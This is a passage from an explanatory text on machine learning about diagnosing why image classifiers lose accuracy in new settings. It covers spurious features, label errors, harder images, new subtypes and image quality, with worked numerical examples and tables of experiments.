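If a remedy such as IRM doesn't improve accuracy at a new hospital, spurious features may not have caused the loss, but there are other possible explanations. The network may still use those features, which IRM allows if the correlation is the same at all the training hospitals. It may have stopped using them but also lost useful features. The developers may have picked the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, which favours shortcuts. Or the correlation may still hold at the new hospital, so ignoring it lowers accuracy.

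*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) found evidence for two of these problems in methods that try to learn the same internal features in every environment. Many succeeded in the training environments but not in new ones. In other cases the features became more alike everywhere but less useful in the new environment, which limited accuracy. Keeping the features fixed and improving only the final classifier helped significantly, even with very basic methods.

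Researchers therefore learn little from a failed remedy unless they also measure how much the model relies on the suspected feature. With photographs, they could test whether swapping the backgrounds changes the model's answers, both before and after applying the remedy. Suppose the swaps stop changing the answers and the model still recognises objects on familiar backgrounds. If accuracy in the new place stays the same, the background probably wasn't the cause of the loss there. If the swaps change the answers as often as before, the remedy hasn't reduced the model's reliance on the background, so its failure to improve accuracy isn't evidence about the cause.

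When a remedy improves a model's accuracy, the improvement doesn't by itself show that a spurious correlation caused the errors. Subsampling and group DRO work well on Waterbirds, where the background is the known problem. But an improvement at a new hospital could come from better regularisation or a better learning rate, which can help a model in ways other than reducing its reliance on a spurious correlation.

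### Rival causes and how to isolate them

A drop in accuracy can have several causes besides spurious features. To isolate the effect of one cause, researchers have to change it while keeping the others the same. The table lists an experiment for each cause.

| Possible cause | What to do | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harder images | Match the two test sets by how reliably people recognise each image | Classes, labelling rules and image quality |
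| Label errors | Have the same experts relabel both test sets without knowing the source | The images and the model's answers |
| New subtypes | Test familiar and new subtypes in the original setting | Background, camera and difficulty |
| Lower image quality | Photograph the same objects with the old and new cameras | Objects, background and lighting |
| Spurious feature | Swap the suspected feature between images | Object, label and image quality |

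Harder images explained about 70% of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. But this result depends on whether researchers use people or models to define difficulty. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) sorts images by a confusion score calculated from a model's class probabilities. Out-of-distribution test sets had higher average scores, and the paper identifies this as a major source of the drop.

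The difficulty score rises when an image contains misleading cues, so difficulty and spurious correlations aren't competing explanations. For example, a photograph of another object against the sea may confuse a model that associates the sea with ships, although a person would find it easy. Matching images by human accuracy avoids counting this effect as difficulty, as long as the spurious feature doesn't mislead people too.

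Label errors can lower measured accuracy a lot even if a model works as well as before. Suppose a two-class model is right in 90% of cases, and a new test set has the wrong label for a random 10% of examples. The model's answer matches the label when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so its measured accuracy is 82%. Correcting the labels would bring the score back to 90%.

New subtypes can have a similar effect. If a model recognises 95% of dogs from familiar breeds and 60% of dogs from new ones, and a fifth of the dogs in the new test set belong to new breeds, its accuracy on that set is 88%. Comparing only the familiar breeds would show no drop. But if new breeds also tend to appear in unfamiliar places, researchers need photographs of them in familiar surroundings to separate the effect of the breed from that of the surroundings.

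To test the effect of image quality, taking a second photograph of the same object is better than blurring an old one, because a real camera may also change colours and contrast. Hospitals can't always scan patients twice for an experiment. They can lower the resolution of existing scans to match the new scanner's, but this tests only the differences someone has thought to copy.

The shares of different causes don't simply add up, because poor image quality can make a spurious feature matter more. Suppose a classifier adds a shape measurement, which averages 1 in favour of the right animal, to a background signal of 0.5 for or against it. The shape measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 in clear photographs and 1 in blurred ones. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

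| | Usual background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 99.9 | 84.1 |
| Blurred photographs | 93.3 | 69.1 |

Accuracy falls by 30.8 points when the background changes and the photographs are blurred. Changing the background lowers accuracy by 15.8 points in clear photographs, or 51% of the total loss, and by 24.2 points in blurred ones, or 79%. Both percentages are correct, so an estimate of how much of the loss a spurious feature explains is incomplete unless researchers specify what else had changed when they measured it.
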